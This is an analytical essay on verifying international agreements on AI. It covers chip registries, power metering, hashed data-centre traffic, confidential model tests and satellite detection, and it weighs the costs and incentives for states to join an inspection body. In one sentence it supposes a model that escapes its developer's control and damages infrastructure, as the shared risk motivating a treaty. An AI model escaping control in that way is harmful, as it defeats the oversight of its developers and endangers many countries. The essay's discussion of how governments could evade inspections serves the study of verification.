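*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organization would check whether the government met common minimum standards. The proposal is modeled on the bodies that set international rules on aviation, shipping and money laundering. Members could refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries and stop selling chips to those countries.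 Because foreign officials would not normally deal with the companies, governments with leading developers would have less reason to fear leaks. A government without enough staff to monitor its own companies could ask the organization to do it.

As with prison monitoring by domestic inspectors, a weakness of this plan is that a rival would have to trust the other country's regulator. The plan also covers only civilian AI.

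*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would build up to inspections in five phases. The agency would start with tests of frontier models, then strengthen the network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that carry out such tests. Next it would develop safeguards, then monitor whether countries followed them. It would try out inspections of data centres only in the last phase. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its rules.

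Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an inspectorate organised like the OPCW, the chemical weapons body, but relying mainly on continuous monitoring. It would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud service use, along with whatever companies volunteered. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important data centres, and would go elsewhere if the data looked unusual or a member asked them to. There is some precedent for relying on monitoring. In the arms control agreements they studied, international inspectorates used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other.

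The most intrusive form of inspection needs hardly any new technology. In AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, inspectors would work alongside staff at AI companies and data centres, question them about their work and examine the equipment by hand. This would make a secret training run very hard to carry out, but it would also give foreign inspectors a close view of the company's research.

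### Four claims to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' task into checking four claims. The first two are that a company did the computing work it declared and that this work complied with the rules. The third is that the company's known data centres did no other large jobs, and the fourth is that nobody has a large data centre that the inspectors don't know about.

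A cheating government will falsify whichever claim is hardest to check. Suppose inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre. The government will hide a data centre, so the chance of catching it is about 30 per cent, however good the other checks are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that they concentrate on chips that inspectors already monitor and pay less attention to tracking new chips and finding hidden ones.

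Baker and colleagues identify six sources of evidence, which they call layers:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

They think each layer could eventually cover all four claims, so the system could still work if one layer failed. They consider only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, because monitoring smaller jobs would intrude on many more people.

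### Buying and installing the chips

Suppose a treaty limits each training run to 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a company buys 20,000 AI chips, each as powerful as NVIDIA's H100, and uses them for 100 days. These figures are invented.

Inspectors would first check where the chips went. Each chip could have its own number in an international registry, and inspectors could check random samples of chips from manufacture until the owner scraps them. This is feasible because few companies make the chips and the equipment needed to produce them. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control each have 6 to 59 manufacturers.

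A registry would show how much compute a company has but not how the company uses it. Rivals would learn the country's computing capacity, and perhaps which buildings to bomb in a war. Baker and colleagues consider this information less sensitive than information about how companies use their chips, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

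The registry would have gaps at the start, because companies already own millions of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They expect researchers could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That many chips would fill fifty data centres the size of the one in this example.

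Governments that restrict chip exports could try some of these methods before any treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspection of data centres as relatively established. It also discusses live video tours in which a remote auditor directs the camera.

Once the company has installed its chips, inspectors could count them and put up cameras without new technology. They would see how the chips are arranged, but they would not see the model, and managed access could hide some of the equipment from them.

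Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check a chip's location without a visit. The chip answers signals from servers in known places, and the time it takes to reply limits how far away it can be. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The method can reveal only a chip's general location, which helps a government that doesn't want to disclose the exact site. But the chip has to prove its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Chips would probably need better protection against tampering before a rival could rely on the method.

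### During the training run

Before training starts, the company would declare its plans. The full record would eventually include the training data, the code and the model's weights, which are the company's most valuable secrets. The company could give inspectors a hash of each file, a short string of characters calculated from it, instead of the file itself. Any change to the file produces a different hash, but nobody can feasibly work out the file from the hash. The company therefore can't swap the files later without the inspectors noticing. Inspectors would need other checks to establish that the company used the files as it claimed, because the hash doesn't prove this.

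Power meters are the simplest way to monitor chips at work. The 20,000 chips would draw about 20 megawatts, and the readings would show when they were busy, but not whether they were training AI, because climate models and financial simulations also keep chips busy. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software using data such as power use and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. That result comes from cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who try to fool it.

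Inspectors could combine such readings with the company's records and look for missing computing time, much as nuclear inspectors look for missing plutonium. Here is how the sum might work for the invented data centre:

| | Chip-days |
|---|---|
| Available (20,000 chips × 100 days) | 2,000,000 |
| Declared training run | 1,500,000 |
| Declared work for customers | 400,000 |
| **Unaccounted for** | **100,000** |

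If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the declared run used about 5.2 × 10^25 operations, roughly half the limit. The missing 5 per cent could have supplied another 3.5 × 10^24. It might be idle time or measurement error. It would hardly matter under this treaty, but the limits in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and under the strictest, the missing time would be enough for more than three runs of the maximum legal size. A rival could also learn from the accounts how long the company's runs take and how efficiently it uses its chips.

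Inspectors could get a more detailed picture by recording the data that enters and leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would sit on every data cable between the data centre and the outside world and calculate hashes of the traffic. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the company could watch the line to make sure nothing else reached them. Later, the inspectors would pick some of the hashes, and the company would send the corresponding data to a secure facility for checking.

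A fairly small sample would be enough. If the company had misreported one record in every thousand, a random sample of 3,200 would have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^3,200) of including at least one false record, however much traffic there was. The device would mainly stop a company from getting the results of secret work out of the building, not from doing the work. It is still only a design, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for several months.

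Another option is to make large training runs physically impractical on some chips. Chips need very fast connections to train a model together, but not to answer users' questions, which mostly means sending out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The group could still serve users but could not usefully join a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine and monitor the wiring but not see any code, so they would learn unusually little. This method would suit chips the company has declared for customer work.

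Meters inside the chips could count operations directly. The H100 already has counters, but its makers designed them to find faults, and software can interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. In those five and a half to eight years, the companies would buy several new generations of chips.

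Security features on existing chips don't have a good record. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security component in 2020. If a flaw turned up in AI chips, firmware updates might not fix it, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore see advantages in separate devices, which engineers can design for security alone and attach to chips that companies already own.

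### After the training run

Inspectors could repeat parts of the declared training run to confirm that it took place. They would choose segments at random, run the same code on the same data, and compare the results with the company's. They would need computers that both the company and its rival trust, because the company can't let the rival's computers hold its model and the rival won't trust the company's.

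In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the two sides would build, inspect and guard together. The company would send in encrypted files, and the centre's computers would check them against the hashes from the original run. The computers would then test whether the work complied with the rules and release only the verdict.

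In principle, this solves most of the disclosure problem, because the inspectors learn little more than whether the company passed. But if the security failed, the rival could get the whole model. A 1 per cent chance of losing a model worth $10 billion is an expected loss of $100 million, which might be far more than the company would lose by letting inspectors count its chips. Governments may also estimate the risk very differently, because each knows more about its own hackers than about the other side's.

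No such data centre exists. Repeating a run also has technical problems. The same calculation can give slightly different results each time, and a company might be able to fake a record that looks reproducible. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might design, build and install some of the separate devices within months. Baker and colleagues are also fairly optimistic, but they warn that many of the technologies have not yet been built or tested against attack.

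Inspectors may need to run safety tests on the finished model, and they have to know that they are testing the right one. Some AI chips can run a program in a sealed area, which keeps the inspectors' questions secret from the company and the model's weights secret from the inspectors. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology group. A rival would still learn something about what the model can do from the results. Scher and Thiergart caution that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so even a perfectly secure test may not show whether a model is dangerous.

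Inspectors can also interview the people who did the work. Published credits list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and a violation would be hard to keep secret among so many people. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but nobody knows how reliable they would be where the government can punish people who talk. An engineer might also reveal a trade secret while answering an innocent question, so Baker and colleagues suggest limiting interviews to agreed topics. Interviews and whistleblower programmes will both become less useful if AI takes over more of the engineers' work, because fewer people will know what happened.

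These checks apply to data centres that a company has declared. Governments can look for undeclared ones with satellites, which need no permission from the country below. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can generally detect data centres with the power of about 10,000 H100s if nobody has tried to hide them. Smaller ones are much harder to tell from ordinary buildings. Even a data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government is actively hiding it. The detection estimate relies on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

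### What works now

The table brings the checks together. "Exposes" means what an inspector or a rival could learn beyond whether the company kept the rules.

| Stage | Check | What it proves | What it exposes | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Chip registry | Where registered chips went | Who owns how much compute | Partly; many older chips are untraced |
| Installation | Counting chips, cameras | Declared chips are present and stay there | Size and layout of the site | Yes, if inspectors can enter |
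| Installation | Remote location check | Roughly where a chip is | Its general location | Not securely enough |
| Declaration | Hashes of files | Nobody has changed the files since | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Training | Power meters | Roughly how hard the chips worked | Timing and scale of the work | Only as a rough guide |
| Training | Recording outside traffic | Traffic matches the declared work | Hashes and their timing | No, only a design |
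| Training | Slow outside connections | Chips can't usefully join a large run | The wiring | Probably, after minor changes to equipment |
| Training | Meters inside chips | Number of operations | How much compute the firm used | No |
| Afterwards | Repeating parts of the run | The declared work took place | A verdict, or the model if security fails | No |
| Finished model | Sealed tests | How the right model performs | Test results | Only in trials |
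| Any stage | Interviews, whistleblowers | What staff know and will say | Anything staff let slip | Yes, but reliability is uncertain |
| Other sites | Satellites | Few large sites remain undeclared | Location and size of sites | Mostly, above about 10,000 chips |

Most of the methods that work today check where the chips are or depend on what people will say. Methods that could check the computing itself without revealing secrets are mostly unfinished. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware methods and similarly found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature.

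Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical inspections can often replace technical methods that don't exist yet. A treaty signed soon would therefore give inspectors more access and reveal more to them than the same treaty signed after several years of engineering. But if negotiators waited, companies would go on training larger models. One solution would be to count chips first and add checks on their use as the devices for this become available.

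### Scoring three proposals

The ten questions below adapt Hafner-Burton and colleagues' index of human rights institutions to AI inspection, with questions about access to buildings and the loss of secrets. Neither they nor the teams behind the AI proposals have used this adaptation. The first five questions concern the sovereignty cost and the other five concern the disclosure cost. Each cost has its own total because a combined total would hide the difference between a body that makes demands on governments and one that learns secrets.

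The table compares Trager and colleagues' certification scheme, the final phase of Belfield's agency (including the chip agreement), and Andersson Sundén and colleagues' inspectorate. A proposal earns a point for each power its main outline clearly includes.

| Question | Certification | Phased agency | New inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must members meet common rules? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Does the body judge whether they comply? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
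| May its inspectors enter data centres? | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can unusual activity trigger an inspection? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Can a member lose trade or chips if it fails? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Sovereignty cost** | **3** | **4** | **4** |
| Does the body collect data on who gets chips? | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Does it monitor data centres continuously? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Do its inspectors see the equipment? | 0 | 1 | 1 |
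| Does it test models before release? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Can its staff read code, training data or weights? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Disclosure cost** | **0** | **3** | **3** |

Certification has almost as high a sovereignty cost as the other two but the lowest disclosure cost. A country would have to change its laws to satisfy outsiders and could lose access to foreign markets if it failed, yet the outsiders would learn very little about its companies. The disclosure cost is set at zero on the assumption that the government doesn't ask the organization to monitor companies on its behalf. It also excludes what the country's own regulator learns, which could leak.

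The two inspectorates get the same totals for different reasons. Belfield's agency could cause a country to lose its supply of advanced chips, while the Uppsala inspectorate could enter a data centre because its monitoring system had detected something unusual. Belfield's agency gets the point for testing models on the assumption that it would itself take part in the tests that begin its first phase. If national institutes did all the testing and shared only a summary, the agency's disclosure score would fall to 2.

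These scores weight all questions equally. Giving the last question more weight would not change the comparison, since none of the three proposals gets that point, but it would affect the score of AI Frontiers' plan to put inspectors beside the researchers. The index also does not measure effectiveness. Certification scores low on disclosure partly because it gives a suspicious rival little evidence.

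### How data centres differ from prisons and weapons plants

In a prison or a weapons plant, the government is usually responsible for what inspectors find. But if inspectors find an illegal run in a private data centre, they may not know whether the customer, the cloud provider or the government is to blame. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and governments to report violations they detect. A government that promptly reported a violation would probably not be behind it, while one that didn't report it would look suspicious.

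Private companies would also compete with the inspectorate for staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW already loses expertise because its staff can stay for only seven years. An AI inspectorate with the same rule would regularly send people who had seen inside several companies back to the job market. Letting inspectors stay longer would reduce that risk, but few engineers may want to stay at a fraction of their former pay.

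The secrets in a data centre are also easier to steal and use than those in a chemical plant. A foreign government that obtains a chemical plant's design still has to build the plant, whereas one that copies a model's weights needs only enough chips to run the model.

Ansari argues that inspectors' equipment doesn't have to be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is roughly the standard for nuclear inspections. That is reasonable for catching a cheating host, because a broken seal gives inspectors a reason to investigate, but it doesn't protect the host's secrets well enough, because a company can't recall weights that someone has already copied.

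The same group of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out. Inspectors enforcing a limit on compute would not need to tell the two apart, but they might still end up next to military equipment. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive facilities, which governments could begin doing now. Harack and colleagues also expect detailed rules on AI inside weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years of work.

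AI also changes much faster than chemical weapons. The inspection procedures that the OPCW began using in 1997 still largely work, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months. Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a fixed compute limit gradually lets more dangerous models through. As an illustration, if the requirement halved every year, a model that needed 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in three years and 6,250 in four. By then, a data centre able to train it would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. Any steady improvement would eventually have the same result.

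Baker and colleagues accept that states probably can't permanently prevent others from reaching a particular level of AI. They think verification could instead give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defences before those models spread. An inspectorate might therefore need to revise its limits often, and every revision would reopen the question of how much access governments have to give.

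Developers can also improve a model without a large new training run, by training an existing model further or finding a better algorithm through small experiments. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only one sets a numerical limit on the compute used for further training, at 10^23 operations. At the speed assumed above, 20,000 chips would perform that many in less than four hours. An inspector looking for missing computing time would have trouble noticing such a short job, let alone a small experiment.

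A treaty could restrict research as well as training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some aren't ready, and Scher warns that some may prove undesirable. Checking research would threaten national sovereignty and company secrets much more than counting chips would, because outsiders could have a say in which questions a country's scientists may study, and anyone who reviewed the code would see the ideas that give a company its lead.

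## Why states would or would not join an AI inspection body

The benefit of joining an AI inspection body depends heavily on who else joins, because limiting training runs is worthwhile for the United States or China only if the other does the same. If either country cancelled a large run while the other went ahead, it would lose ground to its rival. By contrast, a government can use a human rights treaty to bind its successors or impress donors, whatever the other members do.

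### How three kinds of state would decide

The example below uses invented numbers to compare a leading AI state, its closest rival and a state with no frontier developers. The first two, the frontier states, are in a race that is worth 100 to the winner. While they race, all three states risk a shared accident, such as a model that escapes its developer's control and damages infrastructure in many countries. A treaty would stop the race, remove that risk and split the 100 equally between the frontier states. Inspection would reduce each frontier state's payoff by 10, counting sovereignty and disclosure costs together. It would reduce the third state's payoff by only 2, because that state has little to inspect.

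Without a treaty, the payoffs are:

- Leader: 100p − A
- Rival: 100(1 − p) − A
- State without developers: −A

Here p is the leader's chance of winning, and A is the loss each state expects from an accident. With a treaty, the leader and the rival each get 50 − 10 = 40. Each pair in the table gives a state's payoff from the race, then its payoff under the treaty.

| Invented payoffs | Small lead, little fear | Small lead, more fear | Large lead, more fear | Large lead, great fear |
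|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance of winning (p) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected accident loss (A) | 5 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Leader: race, treaty | 55, 40 | 30, 40 | 60, 40 | 30, 40 |
| Rival: race, treaty | 35, 40 | 10, 40 | −20, 40 | −50, 40 |
| State without developers: race, treaty | −5, −2 | −30, −2 | −30, −2 | −60, −2 |
| **Does the leader join?** | **No** | **Yes** | **No** | **Yes** |

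The leader joins if it expects to lose more than 20 from an accident when its lead is small, or more than 50 when its lead is large. The rival wants the treaty in every column because an equal split favours the weaker side. But the weaker side may also have more to hide, as Britain did between the world wars. If the rival's loss from inspection were 45 instead of 10, the treaty would be worth only 5 to it, and it would refuse whenever the lead was small.

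The split doesn't have to be equal. In the third column, the leader could take 80 and leave the rival 20. Inspection would leave them with 70 and 10, which is better for both than racing. No split works in the first column, because the leader would need more than 65 and the rival more than 45. In this model, some deal is possible whenever the expected accident loss is larger than the cost of inspection to each side. The size of the lead affects the terms of a deal but not whether one is possible. Even if both sides were overconfident, and each thought it had a 70 per cent chance of winning, a deal would still be possible as long as each had an expected accident loss of more than 30.

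States are less willing to accept unequal terms. The naval treaty of 1922 allowed Japan only three-fifths of the battleship tonnage it allowed Britain or the United States. Japan signed, but in 1934 it announced that it would withdraw. The benefits of AI would also be harder to divide than tonnage.

Whether the major powers join therefore depends heavily on how much they fear an accident that would harm them all. Trager and colleagues think the permanent members of the UN Security Council share an interest in preventing global catastrophes and in keeping smaller actors from using AI to threaten them. But they think these countries have less common ground on AI than on civil aviation, or on nuclear power, where the countries with nuclear weapons all wanted to stop others from getting them. A government may also fear an accident but think only its rival would be careless enough to cause one,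 in which case it might try to win the AI race sooner instead of stopping.

Even where both sides prefer a treaty to a race, each would most like the other to stop alone. Suppose the rival in the second column did so, and this halved the accident risk. The leader would get 100 − 15 = 85, while the rival would get −25 after subtracting the cost of inspection. So neither will go first. Negotiators can address this with a treaty that binds neither side until both have joined. A state that stays out then faces a rival that is still racing, so the payoff of 85 is no longer available.

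### Whose membership matters

A clause like this has to specify whose membership is essential. For AI, the list could be very short. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs and production data, estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries.

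China's share of the world's AI compute depends on what is measured. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's earlier count, from May 2025, covered the performance of the world's large AI chip clusters and gave China 15 per cent and the United States about three-quarters. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate would be about a third of China's total compute. Smuggling on this scale does not threaten the American lead in computing capacity, but it would make China's declarations to an inspectorate hard to check.

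Ownership is also concentrated, with five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) holding an estimated 71 per cent of global AI compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it, since customers can rent many machines from abroad. The training of frontier models is even more concentrated than the chips. In Poleg's charts of Epoch AI's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute.

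A few other governments matter because of what their companies make. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Belfield adds the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to the list of essential suppliers. With the United States and China, that makes six governments. Including Taiwan would be seriously difficult because few countries recognise it as a state, and China would almost certainly object to its joining a treaty as one.

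The list of states that an inspection treaty needs may also grow. Epoch AI's records include plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which its backers call the largest outside the United States. If they complete it, a treaty without the United Arab Emirates would leave a major AI site uninspected.

### The treaty that needs 44 states

Negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in 1996, chose a much longer list. The treaty would ban all nuclear explosions and allow inspections of suspected tests. It takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have ratified it, according to CTBTO, the organisation preparing for it. All 44 had taken part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors. The Indian magazine Frontline (1999) described the clause as the product of backroom manoeuvres aimed at countries such as India, Pakistan and Israel,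 which could build nuclear weapons but were not among the five recognised nuclear powers. Much as in the invented example, the reasoning was that a government doesn't want to give up testing while a likely rival remains free to test.

Thirty years later, the test ban treaty is still not in force. By the end of August 2026 it had 179 parties, but nine of the 44 states that must ratify it were not among them (*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, The Korea Times, 2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the US position, according to the Arms Control Association.

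The clause gave each of the 44 governments a veto, including those that disliked the treaty most. India refused to join what it called "an unequal treaty", and the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) described this refusal as the main obstacle at the time. In 1999 the US Senate voted against ratification, which gave other reluctant governments a reason to wait. The treaty's supporters can do little except urge the remaining states to ratify. In a declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they regretted those states' lack of progress "for many years".

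The length of the list was itself a problem. If each of 44 governments had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be 0.95^44, or about 10 per cent. It would be 74 per cent for six governments and 90 per cent for two. Governments watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but a longer list still means that more governments can block the treaty.

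The test ban has had some effect even though it is not in force. Countries have carried out fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, compared with more than 2,000 since 1945. Some of that restraint came before the treaty, since the United States had already stopped testing in 1992. The treaty's preparatory organisation also runs monitoring stations around the world that can detect explosions. But no country can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. An AI treaty that was not in force would achieve less, because rivals can't detect a training run from another continent as they can a nuclear explosion.

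Other treaties have had easier conditions for taking effect. The more limited test ban of 1963 needed ratification only by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed the same three countries and any 40 others. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed any 65 states.

An AI treaty could require both the United States and China to join before it takes effect. Requiring members to hold a minimum share of the world's compute sounds more neutral but works badly. On Epoch AI's figures, an 80 per cent requirement would give the United States a veto but let the treaty take effect without China. A requirement above 90 per cent would make China's membership essential, but countries holding little more than half of the 18 per cent outside the United States and China could then block the treaty too. China matters because it is the main rival, which its share of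 the chips doesn't reflect.

Requiring both the United States and China to join would let either government delay the treaty to extract concessions. Belfield expects an AI agency to begin with US allies instead, because of the general hostility between the two powers, Chinese objections to American export controls and Western fears of Chinese espionage. Such an agency could agree on standards and practise inspections, but it would give the United States little reason to limit its own training runs, since China, the country it most wants to restrain, would not be a member.

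### Chips as an inducement

States without frontier developers pose a different problem, because they benefit if the two frontier powers stop racing, whether or not they join the treaty themselves. In the invented example, such a state gets 0 if the treaty takes effect without it and −2 if it joins. It would want the treaty to exist but would let others bear the burden. If enough states stayed out, a company could move a forbidden run to one of them. Belfield calls such a place a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. To get these states to join, the members have to offer them something worth more than 2.

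Access to advanced chips is the most obvious incentive to offer states for joining. Belfield models this on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars members from exporting nuclear material to countries without international safeguards. He argues that withholding chips from a government that broke the rules would be effective because each generation of chips soon falls behind the next, so no country can rely on a stockpile for long. The supplier countries would have their own reasons to enforce the deal, since an accident in a compute haven could harm them, and companies there could undercut those that follow stricter rules.

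Legal access to foreign chips would be valuable to China as well. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as NVIDIA in 2026. It also estimates that Huawei's largest AI data centre, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest in the United States. However, China already gets some foreign chips illegally. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A government will give up less for permission to buy chips if it can easily smuggle them.

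Selling China chips to obtain the treaty could also leave the United States worse off if the treaty later collapsed. China would keep the chips, so the American lead would be smaller than before and, in the example, the United States would have a lower chance of winning. It might sell chips only for use in data centres that inspectors were already monitoring, but it could not retrieve them after a breakdown.

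### Aviation audits and financial blacklists

A treaty's members could also restrict trade with countries that fail its standards. Civil aviation is the best precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how governments oversee their airlines and publishes the results. It can't ban anyone from flying, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. China and the European Union have related rules. A government that wants its airlines to serve these markets has to let outsiders judge its regulator.

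The system also helps countries that fail an audit. Trager and colleagues report that after a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and France, Britain and Singapore provided courses. Without such help, exclusion would mainly punish governments too poor to pass.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering, checks whether a country has the right laws and whether they work in practice. It puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list to warn banks elsewhere to be careful. The threat of being listed can put strong pressure on a country that depends on foreign banks, but it doesn't always work. Iran and North Korea have spent years on the blacklist.

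Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with enforcement tied to trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. The finding is encouraging, but it may partly be a selection effect, because governments are more likely to attach trade penalties to agreements they already intend to enforce.

Punishing a country usually requires other governments to act, and each would rather leave the trouble and expense to someone else. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. Each member would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law, so they would apply automatically unless a legislature changed them. Some shipping rules already work this way. But such a strict agreement would be harder to start, and if one large market left, others could follow.

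AI is harder to keep out of a country than an unsafe airline. An aircraft has a nationality and has to land somewhere, but a customs officer inspecting a car can't see which AI model helped design it. Trager and colleagues accept that countries would need better ways to control software. Excluding its products would also do little to discipline the United States. Other members would have to give up products from a country with most of the world's AI compute, and many would probably rather abandon the rule.

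### Sharing the benefits

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accepted safeguards, and in return Article IV promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, argues that an AI treaty needs a similar bargain, because most countries will refuse binding rules if the leaders in AI appear to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". He also warns that many people in the global South think the nuclear powers never delivered what they promised. A similar promise about AI would have to come with early funding.

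Stauffacher proposes help with adapting open models, which anyone can download, to local languages, farming and health care. Countries in the same region could also share computing centres. He cites Switzerland's Apertus model, whose developers published its weights, training data and methods, as a public good that others can build on. He argues that adapting such models provides most of the value for development at a fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. That would make the bargain affordable, and it would rarely conflict with a limit on very large training runs.

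But an inducement works only if a country can't get it without joining. Stauffacher himself points out that Chinese companies already release several of their leading models for anyone to download, so a government doesn't need to admit inspectors to get them. Shared computing centres, grants and training would work better, because members can reserve them for one another.

Sharing can also spread the danger the treaty is meant to limit. Trager and colleagues note a widespread belief that some countries used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. Model weights would be even riskier to share, since they are easier to use.

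### Learning about one's own companies

A government may also want inspectors to tell it what its own companies are doing. Belfield recalls that, until recently, governments often learned about a new frontier model only when its developer announced it. Trager and colleagues propose an international certification body. A country that let this body monitor its companies would save the cost of building its own technical agency and updating it whenever the standards changed. Its companies might also gain credibility abroad. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared international inspection to elevator inspection, which people trust less if the building's owner does it.

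Joining an inspection body would help a small country with a few AI companies and no specialist staff learn what those companies are doing. The United States and China can order their companies to report to them without a treaty. Joining might help an official who wants a law requiring such reports but faces opposition from the companies, since a treaty would give legislators another reason to pass it. But the government would have to let outsiders see some of the information too.

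These inducements give the leading state little reason to join, because it already has the chips, the largest companies and a great deal of power over market access. It would join mainly to get its rival to hold back and to protect itself against an accident. An organisation could therefore attract a hundred other members with chips and grants and still fail to attract the state with the most compute.

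### Objections from states without a real say

States that are not at the frontier of AI development have reason to worry that powerful states will write the rules. Stauffacher cites a UN finding that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, belong to none of the major international AI governance initiatives. Belfield acknowledges that his chip agreement could face the criticism often made of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it unfairly divides the world into countries that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and countries that are not. He expects that states that import many chips, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could resent losing access for not yet having adopted the required rules.

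Stauffacher proposes that the rules depend on what an AI system can do, regardless of who built it. The same obligations would apply to American, Chinese and European models above the same threshold. This would be fairer than the nuclear system, which exempts five countries from the inspections it requires of everyone else. Most inspections would take place in the most powerful countries, and inspectors would rarely visit states without large data centres.

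Equal rules can still preserve unequal positions. Suppose a treaty set the same compute limit on everyone's training runs. The United States would keep its existing models, chips and experienced engineers, while a country that had just begun would face the same limit with none of these. Stauffacher argues that avoiding a global catastrophe doesn't meaningfully restrict anyone's development. That is true of avoiding the catastrophe itself, but the limit would also block training runs that, in most cases, might never have caused one.

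Belfield replies that countries can lose access to chips even without a treaty. When he wrote in 2024, American export controls already cut China off from the most advanced chips and affected buyers around the world. A treaty would at least tell a country what it had to do to regain access. This may persuade a government that has already lost its supply, but it is a weaker argument that the system is fair, because it treats the suppliers' power to cut others off as fixed.

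States also have a security reason to want more than foreign cloud services. Stauffacher reports that attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, transport and logistics in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting. A government that has seen this may insist on having its own computing capacity and be reluctant to tell an international registry where that capacity is.

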